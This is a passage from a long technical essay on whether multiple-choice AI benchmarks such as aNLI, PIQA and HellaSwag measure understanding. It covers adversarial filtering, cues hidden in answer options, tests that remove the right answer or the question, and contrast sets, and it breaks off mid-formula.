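People scored 94.9% on the validation set. BERT usually did better than GPT on other benchmarks, but it came last on this dataset. That did not surprise Bisk and colleagues, who had filtered the dataset with BERT.

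### The adversary loses the most

This effect is easier to measure in the aNLI results, which include the same two models with the roles reversed. When GPT was the adversary, GPT lost 27 points and BERT lost 16. When BERT was the adversary, BERT lost 19 and GPT lost 17. Each model lost more points when it was the adversary, but filtering with one also made the test much harder for the other. Bhagavatula and colleagues took this as a reasonable sign, though no guarantee, that the dataset would stay difficult for new models.

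Another result in the table suggests that the filter removed more than artifacts. With GPT as the adversary, BERT scored almost 7 points higher when it processed both observations together than when it processed them separately. This advantage disappeared when BERT was the adversary.

The task is supposed to require reading the observations together. Bhagavatula and colleagues give the example of Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. A rude cashier could explain the frustration alone, but the better explanation, that the store had only corn tortillas, depends on knowing what Carl wanted. If BERT had learned to connect observations in this way, the filter would have replaced the items it solved by doing so, along with those it solved by a cue.

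In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues applied AFLite to the validation sets of two inference datasets, MNLI and SNLI, and two multiple-choice datasets, SocialIQA and Cosmos QA. They filtered each set with 18 different models as adversaries and tested fine-tuned versions of the same 18 models on every filtered set.

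Stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. A model almost always dropped several places on the set it had helped to filter, and none rose.

The order could be unstable even if the filter is fair, because a few lucky answers can change the ranking when all models score between 35% and 45%. On the two multiple-choice datasets, which are closer to aNLI and PIQA, models stayed well above chance and the better ones still tended to rank higher. Even so, PIQA's results are a poor basis for concluding that GPT knows more about the physical world than BERT.

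The model used to filter a test doesn't always score lowest on it. WinoGrande was filtered using RoBERTa, which still scored 79.1%, while BERT scored 64.9%. Filtering may have lowered RoBERTa's score more than BERT's, and RoBERTa may still have scored higher because it was the better model. The ranking after filtering doesn't show how much each score fell, so a fair comparison needs scores from before and after.

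### Do the filtered tests resist word matching?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, describes PIQA as a test that "resists surface heuristics" because its options are close in plausibility. Whether this is true depends on the heuristic. As earlier sections described, neither lexical overlap nor cosine similarity helps much on aNLI. In most PIQA items, the options differ by only small edits, so their overlap with the question can't differ much. Filtering may have contributed to this, but it targets any cue the adversary can use, not just overlap.

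If BERT scores an option higher for sharing words with the observations, the pairs with the smallest gaps in the aNLI algorithm will tend to combine a low-overlap right answer with a high-overlap distractor. The filter could then make the overlap rule do worse than guessing, as the ARC solvers did on the Challenge Set. If BERT's scores don't depend on overlap, the filter would leave overlap as it was.

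Phang and colleagues found that the weakest models did slightly better on some datasets as the adversary got stronger, which fits the first case. One explanation they offer is that weak models rely on simple heuristics, such as the overlap rules that HANS tests. A weak adversary would then leave behind the items where those heuristics fail, and other weak models would do worse than chance on them. A stronger adversary would get these items right and remove them. They didn't test this explanation by measuring overlap.

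aNLI shows no sign of such a reversal, since the simple classifier that used overlap scored close to chance. But the researchers did not report how well overlap worked on the original pairs, so the workers' editing may have equalised overlap before the filter was applied.

The table above also shows that a better adversary doesn't necessarily remove more of a given cue. BERT scored 55.9% from the options alone when GPT was the adversary, and 59.5% when BERT was. The BERT adversary was given the observations as well as the options, and making items hard for it didn't remove the cues in the options.

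The clearest evidence that word association doesn't help on a filtered set comes from WinoGrande. Sakaguchi and colleagues gave models only the options and the words next to the blank, such as "because the … is too large". RoBERTa scored 50.0% and BERT 51.9%, about what guessing would give. However, crowd workers had already screened the items for this problem, and there is no score from before filtering for comparison.

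PIQA did worse on a related check. Branco, Branco and colleagues (2021), in *Shortcutted Commonsense*, retrained models on parts of the input for several benchmarks. These are the results for RoBERTa-Large, which was not PIQA's adversary:

| Percent correct | Guessing | Options only | Full input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIQA | 50 | 73.5 | 79.5 |
| ARC Challenge Set | 25 | 24.5 | 43.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 21.8 | 73.8 |

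Without seeing the goal, RoBERTa still got 80% of its lead over guessing on PIQA, so the options contained cues that AFLite had missed or that BERT couldn't use. Seeing the goal added only 6 points in total, whether from understanding the task, lexical overlap, topical relatedness or anything else that depends on the goal. Surface similarity to the goal therefore can't have added much to what RoBERTa already got from the options.

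CommonsenseQA held up far better, probably because the same related concepts are right answers to some questions and distractors in others. The comparison suggests that writing distractors carefully can reduce cues in the options more than filtering afterwards.

Branco and colleagues found no simple explanation for the PIQA result. The correct answer appeared about equally often in each position, and no word was both frequent and predictive enough to account for the score. Memorization didn't explain it either. About 13% of the items shared a run of eight words with text that models had trained on, but RoBERTa still scored 78.9% on the rest.

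They conclude that the model was probably using more complicated shortcuts. Another possibility is that RoBERTa used some physical knowledge to reject options that would be odd for any goal, such as the tin can in the pillow item. Branco and colleagues doubt that the wrong solutions are generally so nonsensical. But a model can prefer the right answer even when the distractor is only slightly odder, and the options-only test doesn't show whether the model is using this kind of knowledge or picking up on a habit of the writers.

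They also replaced words in the items with close synonyms until RoBERTa's answer changed. Its accuracy fell from 79.5% to about 31% on PIQA and from 73.8% to about 54% on CommonsenseQA. The researchers treat these drops as a sign that the model relies on shortcuts. Some of the drop comes from the method, which searches for replacements that cause a mistake. A synonym can also matter more in PIQA because its options often differ by only a word or two.

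### The case for filtering, and what it costs

Le Bras and colleagues defend AFLite mainly by pointing to what models learn from filtered data. They trained RoBERTa-Large separately on all 550,000 sentence pairs in SNLI, on the 182,000 pairs left after filtering, and, as a control, on 182,000 pairs chosen at random. They then tested each version on the HANS pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer.

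| Percent correct where overlap misleads | All of SNLI | Random subset | Filtered subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same words in any order | 88.4 | 56.6 | 94.1 |
| Unbroken run of words | 28.2 | 19.6 | 46.3 |
| Complete clause or phrase | 21.7 | 13.8 | 38.5 |

RoBERTa did better when trained on the filtered pairs than on three times as much unfiltered data. This is the best evidence that adversarial filtering can weaken a model's reliance on overlap, even though the filter doesn't measure overlap. But the last two scores are still below the 50% that guessing would give.

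The table also leaves out the pairs where overlap gives the right answer. A model that had only become less likely to answer that one sentence implies another would improve on the pairs shown here and get worse on the others. After six passes through MNLI, BERT-base had stopped following overlap but had not become much better at the task.

Any such benefit depends on filtering the training data, so it could apply to PIQA but not to aNLI, where the training set still contains every sentence the workers wrote.

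They also defend filtering by arguing that it hurts models much more than people. With a stricter filter on SNLI, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, while human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%. Training on less data explains only a small part of RoBERTa's drop, because it scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size. A RoBERTa model that saw only the second sentence of each pair fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter did remove many cues of the kind it was meant to remove.

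People's scores still fell by 10 points, and Le Bras and colleagues accept that AFLite may remove items that are easy for good reasons. Phang and colleagues found a further problem in MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labelled each validation item. These labellers agreed on nearly all of the items that AFLite removed in its first round but agreed less on those that remained, and agreement fell further as the adversary model got stronger.

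Some of the remaining items may be difficult, while others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. A model that gives a sensible answer to a mislabelled item loses a point, and these items make up a larger share of the test after filtering. PIQA removed items on which people disagreed before running AFLite, which should limit the problem there. Still, some of RoBERTa's supposed mistakes on PIQA were correct answers that took a web search to verify.

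Selecting difficult training data can also affect confidence. *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* (Li and Michael, 2022) compared RoBERTa models trained on ordinary sentence pairs with one trained only on pairs from ANLI, which people wrote to fool a model. The models had similar accuracy, but the one trained on ANLI was much more confident on pairs that people disagreed about. Mixing in ordinary data removed this effect. Because people wrote the ANLI pairs, the study doesn't show that filtering existing data with AFLite has the same effect.

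Phang and colleagues suggest using several different adversaries together, so that the filtering doesn't put any single model at a disadvantage. This would take more computing and wouldn't solve the problem of ambiguous items, which appeared with every adversary they tried. They also advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the model that filtered it.

### Scores in later years

Filtering kept aNLI hard for about as long as models stayed similar to BERT. By 2022, the best classifier that Kadiķis and colleagues trained got 89% of the validation items right, close to the 91.4% people scored on the test set. BERT had also scored roughly 89% before filtering lowered its score by 19 points. On PIQA, Gopher scored 80.5% in 2021, already slightly above the fine-tuned RoBERTa.

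Developers still use PIQA. *Global PIQA* notes that the technical reports for Llama 3 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025) both include it. Branco and colleagues' findings make a high PIQA score hard to interpret, because a newer model can use the cues in the options at least as well as RoBERTa could.

On the more recent *Global PIQA*, several of the best commercial models average over 90% across its languages. Its organisers read English translations of the items and dropped those that looked trivially easy, rather than filtering with an adversarial model. This doesn't disadvantage any particular model, but it may have left in cues that people can't see.

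The benchmark has one set of items that people wrote separately in each language and another set of 103 questions translated into 131 language varieties. The translated questions have four options instead of two, so random guessing scores 25%. On these, even the best commercial model scores 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best, and the best open model averages more than 25 points lower in the languages of Sub-Saharan Africa than in those of Europe or East Asia. Because the questions are the same in every language, such gaps probably reflect differences in the model's reading comprehension more than its knowledge of everyday objects.

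## What models choose when the right answer is removed

Careful writing and filtering both leave the right answer among the options. A model that picks it may still favor options that resemble the prompt, and removing the right answer is one way to test for this. Shen and Kejriwal did so in 2022 with four commonsense benchmarks and concluded that resemblance to the prompt can strongly affect which option a model chooses, even when that option is wrong.

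### Replacing the right option with an unrelated one

Shen and Kejriwal fine-tuned separate copies of a publicly available RoBERTa-based system on aNLI, PIQA, SocialIQA and HellaSwag. The system scored over 80% on average. They then replaced the right option in each test item with the right option from another randomly chosen item, leaving the prompt and the distractors unchanged. In one aNLI item about someone named Kat, a sentence about someone named Jim replaced the right answer. Every option was now meant to be wrong, but the original distractors were usually closer to the prompt than the replacement.

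They measured the model's preference as a gap in confidence:

gap = average confidence in the original distractors − confidence in the replacement

Shen and Kejriwal argue that if only correctness mattered, the model would assign equal confidence to all wrong options and the gap would be 0. A positive gap means it assigns more confidence to the original distractors than to the replacement. In a two-option item, for example, a confidence of 0.2 in the replacement leaves 0.8 for the distractor, so the gap is 0.6.

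The gap was positive on all four benchmarks and largest on aNLI. RoBERTa picked the replacement in 13% of aNLI items and 37% of PIQA items. A model choosing at random would pick it in 50% of items on either benchmark.

*Quantifying confidence shifts in a BERT-based question answering system* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2023), a later journal article, covers only HellaSwag and SocialIQA but gives the average confidences. The gaps in the last column can be calculated from the other figures, because an item's confidences add up to 1.

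| | Confidence in the right answer, before | Confidence in the replacement, after | If indifferent | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag (4 options) | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| SocialIQA (3 options) | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The small gap on HellaSwag makes sense because its distractors are on topic but are machine-written nonsense, while the replacement comes from a real text but is off topic.

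When the right answer was removed, RoBERTa apparently moved most of its confidence to one of the remaining distractors rather than spreading it evenly. The article's measure of how much confidence varied between options fell only from 0.36 to 0.31 on HellaSwag and from 0.33 to 0.30 on SocialIQA. (The article calls these figures variances, but they are probably standard deviations, because four confidences that add up to 1 can't have a variance above 0.25.)

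A tester therefore can't rely on low confidence as a warning that no option is right. Shen and Kejriwal tested this by mixing original and altered items and labelling an item as altered if the model's highest confidence fell below the average. This sorted 62% of the HellaSwag items and 55% of the SocialIQA items correctly, but only 46% on aNLI and 41% on PIQA, which is worse than tossing a coin. On those two tests, then, RoBERTa was often more confident without a right answer than with one. On PIQA this may be because the original options are so alike that they get similar scores, whereas the replacement is completely different text.

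They also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on several question formats, without fine-tuning it on each benchmark. It picked the replacement 24% of the time on aNLI and 26% on PIQA. These figures come from three samples of 50 items each, so the margin of error is about seven points, and both are clearly below 50%. UnifiedQA picked the original distractor more often than RoBERTa did on PIQA and less often on aNLI.

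The 2023 article also tests GPT-3.5 Turbo, which declined to answer 13.5% of the altered items on each of the two benchmarks. The article doesn't report how often the model picked the replacement on the rest.

### Missing prompts, wrong prompts and extra options

Shen and Kejriwal ran three other tests. In two of them, they kept the original options but changed the prompt, deleting it in one test and replacing it with the prompt from another random item in the other. No option is right in either case, so they counted how often the model picked the option that used to be right.

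| Percent choosing the formerly right option | Guessing | RoBERTa, no prompt | RoBERTa, wrong prompt | UnifiedQA, no prompt | UnifiedQA, wrong prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aNLI | 50 | 64 | 59 | 59 | 63 |
| PIQA | 50 | 73 | 72 | 58 | 68 |
| SocialIQA | 33 | 46 | 40 | 38 | 34 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 66 | 61 | 34 | 28 |

RoBERTa did better than guessing throughout, so the options themselves contain cues. On PIQA, replacing the goal with a completely unrelated one changed its choices barely more than removing the goal did.

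The replacement is the right answer to another item, so it should have many of the cues that make right answers recognisable without a prompt, while the original distractor was written to be wrong. If RoBERTa had relied only on these cues, it should have favoured the replacement. On PIQA it instead picked the original distractor 63% of the time, so something about how that option related to the goal must have outweighed the cues.

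In the last test, Shen and Kejriwal kept the right answer but replaced the original distractors with right answers from other items, giving 5, 10 or 15 options in total. With five options and randomly chosen distractors, RoBERTa's confidence in the right answer was higher than on the original items in three of the benchmarks. The exception was PIQA, where every added option may have looked like a right answer.

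Adding options chosen for their similarity did more harm. With five options, confidence fell significantly on every benchmark except aNLI. With 15, the tester might have to count RoBERTa as correct on PIQA whenever the right answer was among its top seven or eight choices to match its original accuracy.

The paper gives two accounts of how the similar options were chosen. In one, they had the highest cosine similarity to the prompt, and in the other, they came from the items with the most similar prompts. Under either method, some of the added options could be right. An answer to "How do you wake up a tablet?" may also answer "How do you turn on an iPad screen?", and the paper mentions no check for this. Part of the drop could therefore come from the model choosing an added option that is also correct.

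UnifiedQA averaged about 14% with five options, below the 20% expected from guessing. Shen and Kejriwal suspect that the model can't handle many long options, so this result is weak evidence about similarity.

RoBERTa without fine-tuning showed no preference in the replacement test, but its answers to the original items were also no better than guesses. Because it hadn't learned to answer the questions, its result can't show whether the preference comes from fine-tuning.

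### Choosing the least bad answer

It isn't obvious that a good model should be indifferent between wrong answers. The paper's example from PIQA asks how to turn on an iPad screen. The right answer is to press the lock button and the distractor is to press the volume button. Suppose the answer to the pillow item replaces the right one:

- Press the volume button.
- Blow into a trash bag and tie with rubber band.

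Anyone who had to choose would press the volume button, because it is at least on the device. Lexical overlap can't explain this choice, since neither option shares a word with the question. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) suggest in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* that language models often answer this way, choosing the least wrong option instead of one that is distinctly right.

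The classifier can only rank the options, so to be indifferent it would have to rank an almost correct option no higher than an unrelated one. Shen and Kejriwal note in their 2023 article that one can expect language models to prefer the related distractors. They didn't give the altered items to people, so there is no human preference to compare with RoBERTa's.

In some items, the original distractor may become the right answer. Bhagavatula and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of aNLI's distractors make a coherent but less plausible story. If the only alternative is about a stranger, such a distractor is the better explanation, and a model that chooses it has answered correctly.

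Removing the right answer can leave another option that seems correct. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, excluded questions with this problem. Their example asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed its basic structure. The right answer is a fetus, but without it, "an embryo" becomes tempting because it is the stage just before. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed the right answer from 100 medical exam questions, had a clinician check that no remaining option was correct, and ended up with 68 questions in their test.

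Shen and Kejriwal checked samples by hand, mainly to make sure that the new option didn't answer the prompt. But a nearly correct option that becomes acceptable once the better answer is removed would pass that check.

Names may also explain the large preference on aNLI, though this explanation doesn't apply to PIQA. Because of aNLI's rule about names, the original distractor usually names the person in the story and the replacement usually names someone else. A program that only matched the word "Kat" would choose the original distractor, and so would a reader who understood that the story is about Kat and that Jim has no part in it.

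### What the word-overlap check could detect

Shen and Kejriwal checked whether RoBERTa's choices were linked to words shared between the prompt and the options. They divided all the options into those RoBERTa had chosen and those it had rejected. Most of the words that either group shared with the prompts were stopwords. Word counts in the two groups had a correlation between 0.982 and 0.997 on every benchmark, so the groups had nearly the same vocabulary. They also found no significant difference in length between the groups, and the right answer was about equally likely to be in any position.

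They concluded that surface irregularities in the benchmarks probably don't explain the model's preferences. But the correlation would miss overlap even if the model relied on nothing else. Suppose, for instance, that a benchmark has only these two items:

| Prompt | Chosen option | Rejected option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A story about Kat | Kat took a nap | Jim took a nap |
| A story about Jim | Jim took a nap | Kat took a nap |

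The model always picks the option that repeats the name in the prompt. The chosen and rejected options each contain "Kat" once, "Jim" once and "took a nap" twice, so the correlation between their word counts is exactly 1. Pooling the options removes the information about which prompt each one belonged to, which is needed to measure overlap.

The correlation could show that a model favours or avoids particular words, such as "never", across a whole benchmark. The effect would have to be strong to show up, because very common words dominate the counts, and any two large collections of everyday English sentences will use words like "the" and "to" at similar rates.

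The finding about stopwords is also weak evidence. An option can share five stopwords and one name with its prompt, and the name may determine the model's choice. The check also seems to cover the original items, where the model usually chose the right option, and not the altered items, where the preference appeared.

The conclusion of the 2023 article is instead that the model picks the wrong option that seems closest to the prompt, typically because the two have more words in common. The article's overlap check, unchanged from the 2022 paper, doesn't show this. Neither version establishes whether shared words affected the model's choices.

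A more informative check would use the margin within each altered item, which is the original distractor's overlap with the question minus the replacement's. If shared words make the model more likely to choose an option, it should choose the original distractor more often when this margin is large. This check requires only the prompts, options and model choices.

### When a model can reject every option

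Later studies address the problem of forced choice by letting the model say that no answer is right. They usually replace the right option with "none of the above" or something similar. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, point out that this cuts the connection between the right answer and the question, in both words and concepts. A model that picks the option most similar to the question should almost never choose "none of the above".

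Models from 2023 to early 2025 lost a lot of accuracy on such items. This table gives some results on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

| Study and test | Model | Original (%) | "None" is right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 9 |
| Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 40 |
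| Sánchez Salido and colleagues, MMLU | o3-mini | 89 | 65 |
| Tam and colleagues, MMLU | DeepSeek-V3 | 90.8 | 65.7 |
| Bedi and colleagues, MedQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 42.6 |
| Bedi and colleagues, MedQA | o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 |
| Bedi and colleagues, MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 |

The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had the smallest drops in accuracy on the medical questions. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that models match familiar patterns instead of reasoning, but the test had only 68 questions, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

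None of these three studies measured how similar the options were to the question, and several other things could lower the scores. Sánchez Salido and colleagues note that "none of the above" is common in tests but rarely the right answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it. This could explain why GPT-3.5 scored 9% when guessing would give 25%. Ruling out every option is also harder than recognising one good answer. Tam and colleagues cite a study of students whose average score fell from 61% to 42% when "none of the above" was right.

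The wording of the correct option also affects accuracy. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) gave GPT-3.5 mathematical word problems with five options, the last of which was always correct. The model scored 32.3% when that option read "None of the above" and 16.7% when it read "Something else". Neither phrase resembles a mathematics problem, so similarity to the question can't explain the difference.

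Tam and colleagues also trained a small Llama 3 model on questions that included "none of the above". Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was a distractor. Some of the improvement probably came from the model choosing that option more readily rather than judging the others better.

Models can fail to reject wrong options even when the question and options share few words. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that read images on identifying birds. When the right species was removed from the options, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "none of the above" only 3.2% of the time. The evidence against each species was in the picture, so repeated words can't have been the main cause of the model's mistakes, although every species listed was on topic.

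More recent models do better but still make errors. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 mathematics questions and told the models to abstain if no option was valid. A right answer would earn four points, a wrong one would lose one point and abstaining would score zero. To separate failure to abstain from ignorance, they looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in every earlier run. GPT-5 still chose a wrong option on 10.2% of these, Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4% and GPT-4.1-nano on 45.5%.

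Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time when told only about the scoring, but only 9.1% when the instructions mentioned that there might be no valid option. Raising the penalty from half a point to two points had little effect. So some apparent attraction to wrong answers may come from the assumption, usually correct in a test, that one of the options is right.

On 340 questions from many subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option for 42.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, compared with 12.8% in mathematics. Tam and colleagues likewise found smaller drops in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Their explanation is that a model can work out a mathematical answer first and then check whether it is listed, whereas an ethics question requires comparing the options. Similarity could influence the choice more when a model compares options, but neither study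 tested this.

### Related and unrelated wrong answers

The clearest recent evidence that models tend to choose wrong answers related to the question comes from *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026). Munot tested three decision models, commercial models that return a probability for each option in a list instead of writing text. One of the datasets was HotpotQA, where the model has to find the passages that support the answer to a question.

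He removed all the supporting passages and added "none of the above". The remaining passages came from other questions in one version and were the question's own distractors in the other.

| Percent choosing "none of the above" | Passages from other questions | The question's own distractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 100 | 84 |
| Liquid d1 | 100 | 88 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 100 | 79 |

The models chose a related passage in 12% to 21% of cases, but almost never chose an unrelated one. A general reluctance to choose "none of the above" can't explain the difference, because it was the right answer in both versions.

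Distractors that share words with the question still tend to share its topic too. One question asks whether Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin is older, and nearly all of its distractors are about tennis tournaments and mention Rubin. A model could choose one of them because it contains her name, because it is about tennis, or because a passage about Rubin might reasonably help answer the question.

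Munot's other results are harder to interpret. When models had to decide which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case violated, and the correct answer was none, they chose "none of the above" only 7% to 37% of the time. All the options were on topic, but there was no version with unrelated options for comparison, so the low rates may only reflect how difficult the legal judgement is.

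Without a "none of the above" option, the models' confidence in their top choice on the HotpotQA lists averaged 0.49 to 0.71 even when the passages were unrelated. The averages exclude lists that GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer, which were almost half of all the lists of unrelated options. High confidence in a wrong option therefore doesn't by itself indicate that the option resembles the prompt.

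Confidence can also depend on position. Munot gave three models five identical copies of the right answer, and two of the models chose the first copy in 76% to 98% of cases. Researchers who measure the gap in confidence need to shuffle the options, or they may mistake an effect of position for one of content.

### Separating words from topic

To find out whether shared words or a shared subject attract a model, a tester could write wrong options in which the two vary independently. This invented item uses the goal "Stop a tap from dripping":

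| | Shares two words with the goal | Shares no words with the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same topic | Paint the dripping tap | Polish the leaky faucet |
| Different topic | Stop the tap dancer | Fold the paper twice |

Each option has four words, so the lexical overlap is 0.5 in the left column and 0 in the right. An indifferent model would choose each option 25% of the time over many such items. Suppose that it instead chooses options like the painted tap 40% of the time, the polished faucet 30%, the tap dancer 20% and the folded paper 10%. Then:

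effect of shared words = (40 + 20) − (30 + 10) = 20 points

effect of shared topic = (40 + 30) − (20 + 10) = 40 points

The effect of topic could reflect a reasonable preference for the least bad answer. The effect of words is harder to justify, especially in the bottom row. Stopping a tap dancer fixes a leak no better than folding paper does, so a model that prefers it is probably matching words. The test also needs human answers to the same items under the same forced choice, because people may be drawn to repeated words too.

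The tester would also need to rule out cues in the options themselves. A model might choose "Stop the tap dancer" for reasons unrelated to the leak, perhaps because it is more vivid. Using the same four options with a different goal, such as ending a dance show early, would reveal this, because the dancer would then be on topic instead of the faucet.

An easier version could reuse Shen and Kejriwal's altered aNLI items. Changing "Jim" to "Kat" in the replacement would remove most of the difference in names while leaving the rest of the sentence off topic. If RoBERTa then chose the replacement much more often than 13% of the time, the name must have caused a large part of its preference.

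The replacement could also be on topic from the start. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this with questions about Arctic science, replacing the right answer with another checked distractor and including an option to abstain in both versions of each question. A model can't reject the new option just for being off topic, so the test better measures whether the model notices that the right answer is missing.

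For an ordinary benchmark, the tester should also run the tap item with the folded paper replaced by a right answer, such as "Replace the worn washer". A model that prefers the painted tap to every other wrong answer may still choose the washer whenever it is offered, and then the preference would not lower its score.

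## Testing whether the question determines the answer

Removing the right answer shows which wrong options a model tends to choose, but not what its score on the ordinary test depends on. To find that out, researchers change other parts of the test. Most of these tests remove or replace the question, which shows how well a model can do without reading the original question, but not whether the model favours options that resemble it.

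### Scores without the question

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, asked four open models for the letter of the right option without showing them the question. Each prompt included 5 to 25 solved examples, also without questions. The models were Llama 2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2, and the benchmarks were HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC's Challenge Set. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always giving the most common correct letter. The largest gain over that baseline was 33 percentage points, on HellaSwag, where Llama 2 got 58.5% right.

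The researchers tested three explanations, starting with memory. They gave the models the question with four identical copies of the right answer, or with four empty options, so that only a model that remembered the right answer's letter could beat guessing. The models beat guessing only once, and barely. This is good evidence against memory of the letters, but it doesn't rule out memory of the right answer's wording, which wouldn't help a model choose between identical options.

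Next, the researchers showed the models one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. On ARC and MMLU, the models did better when they saw all four options together, so they must have been comparing the options. In the third test, a model had to guess the missing question from the options and then answer the question it had guessed. This worked about as well as answering directly. The researchers read 43 ARC items where Llama 2 had chosen the right answer this way and had guessed a question that one of the options could answer. In 42% of them, the guessed question meant the same as the real one.

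A model can do even better with training. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on other items from the same benchmark.

| Percent correct | Guessing | Trained on options only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
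| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

Some of these benchmarks are attempts to fix others. TruthfulQA got a second version after other researchers showed that picking the odd one out often gave the right answer. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up part of HellaSwag. When models see only the options and have no training, they do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. With training, Qwen3-4B did better on GoldenSwag. The cleaning had removed cues that models can use without training but left others that they can learn.

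MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and a language model wrote most of the additional ones. The trained model got slightly more items right on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though more options should make guessing harder. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options, so a low score from one model doesn't mean the options contain few cues.

### Shortcuts that models can use and shortcuts that they do use

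These experiments show that a model can answer many items from the options alone. It may still use the question when it has one, even on those items.

Suppose half the items in a four-option test contain a cue that gives away the right answer, and two models can both detect it. Without the question, each model gets the items with a cue right and guesses on the rest, for a score of 62.5%. With the question, Model C uses it on every item and answers 90% of all items correctly. Model D follows the cue when there is one and uses the question only when there isn't. It gets 80% of the items without a cue right, so it also scores 90% overall.

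| Percent correct | Model C | Model D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Options only | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| With the question, items with a cue | 90 | 100 |
| With the question, items without a cue | 90 | 80 |
| With the question, all items | 90 | 90 |
| Same options used with two different questions | 90 | 65 |

Both models have the same overall score and the same options-only score, so subtracting one score from the other doesn't distinguish them. The models differ in the last row, which assumes that the tester uses each set of options twice, with two questions that have different answers. Model D follows the cue to the same option both times and is right once, so it correctly answers 50% of these items and 80% of the items without a cue.

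A collection of such pairs is called a contrast set. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built one from 7,611 existing questions in six science and commonsense benchmarks, including PIQA, CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA. Their program worked like this:

1. Find two questions where the right answer to each is a distractor for the other. The wording can differ slightly, as with "rain" and "rainfall", if the embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.85.
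2. Discard the other distractors and give both questions the same two options.
3. Choose the largest possible number of pairs in which no question appears twice.

This produced 820 questions. One asks what some aerosols block, and another asks what increases moisture. Both have the same two options, "the sun", which is correct for the first, and "rain", which is correct for the second. A model that ignores the questions can get only half of such a set right.

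Balepur and Rudinger gave 12 open models the questions and options from the original collection and from the contrast set, and compared the models' rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in a different order) / (all pairs)

The result was 0.88 when the prompt contained five solved examples and 0.91 when it contained ten. Twelve models form 66 pairs, so these values mean that only about three or four pairs changed order. Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models owed its rank mainly to cues in the options.

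This is a reasonable conclusion about ranks, but we can infer less from it about scores. If all 12 models were like Model D, they would all lose points on the contrast set and the ranking would stay the same. The scores are difficult to compare directly because the contrast set has two options per question, while the original items have up to eight.

The contrast set doesn't test for surface similarity either. In the example above, neither option shares a word with either question except "the", but "moisture" goes with "rain" and "temperatures" goes with "the sun", so a model that only matched topics could get both right. In principle, a program that matched words could score 100% on a contrast set, since the questions are different and each could resemble its own answer. The set can show that a model uses the question, but the model might use it only to look for related words.

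### How much the question changes each option's score

Contrast sets need suitable pairs of questions. Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, instead used ordinary items and compared the probabilities that a model assigns to the options with and without the question. They counted a choice as driven by the options if most of the gap between the scores of the model's top two options was already there without the question.

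By this measure, the options drove about 50% to 60% of choices in the cloze formulation, and about 20% to 40% when the prompt listed the options. The share generally fell as models got larger. Dividing scores by length didn't reduce it.

A choice driven by the options can still be right. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, 32% of these choices were right in the cloze formulation, compared with 59% of those driven by the question. When the model answered with a letter, the figures were closer, at 60% and 70%. The measure shows where a preference came from, so a tester has to check separately whether the choice was right.

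Cho and colleagues then proposed a new way to score the options, called Normalized Probability Shift by the Question (NPSQ). For an option x, a question Q and the list of options C, it is

NPSQ = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

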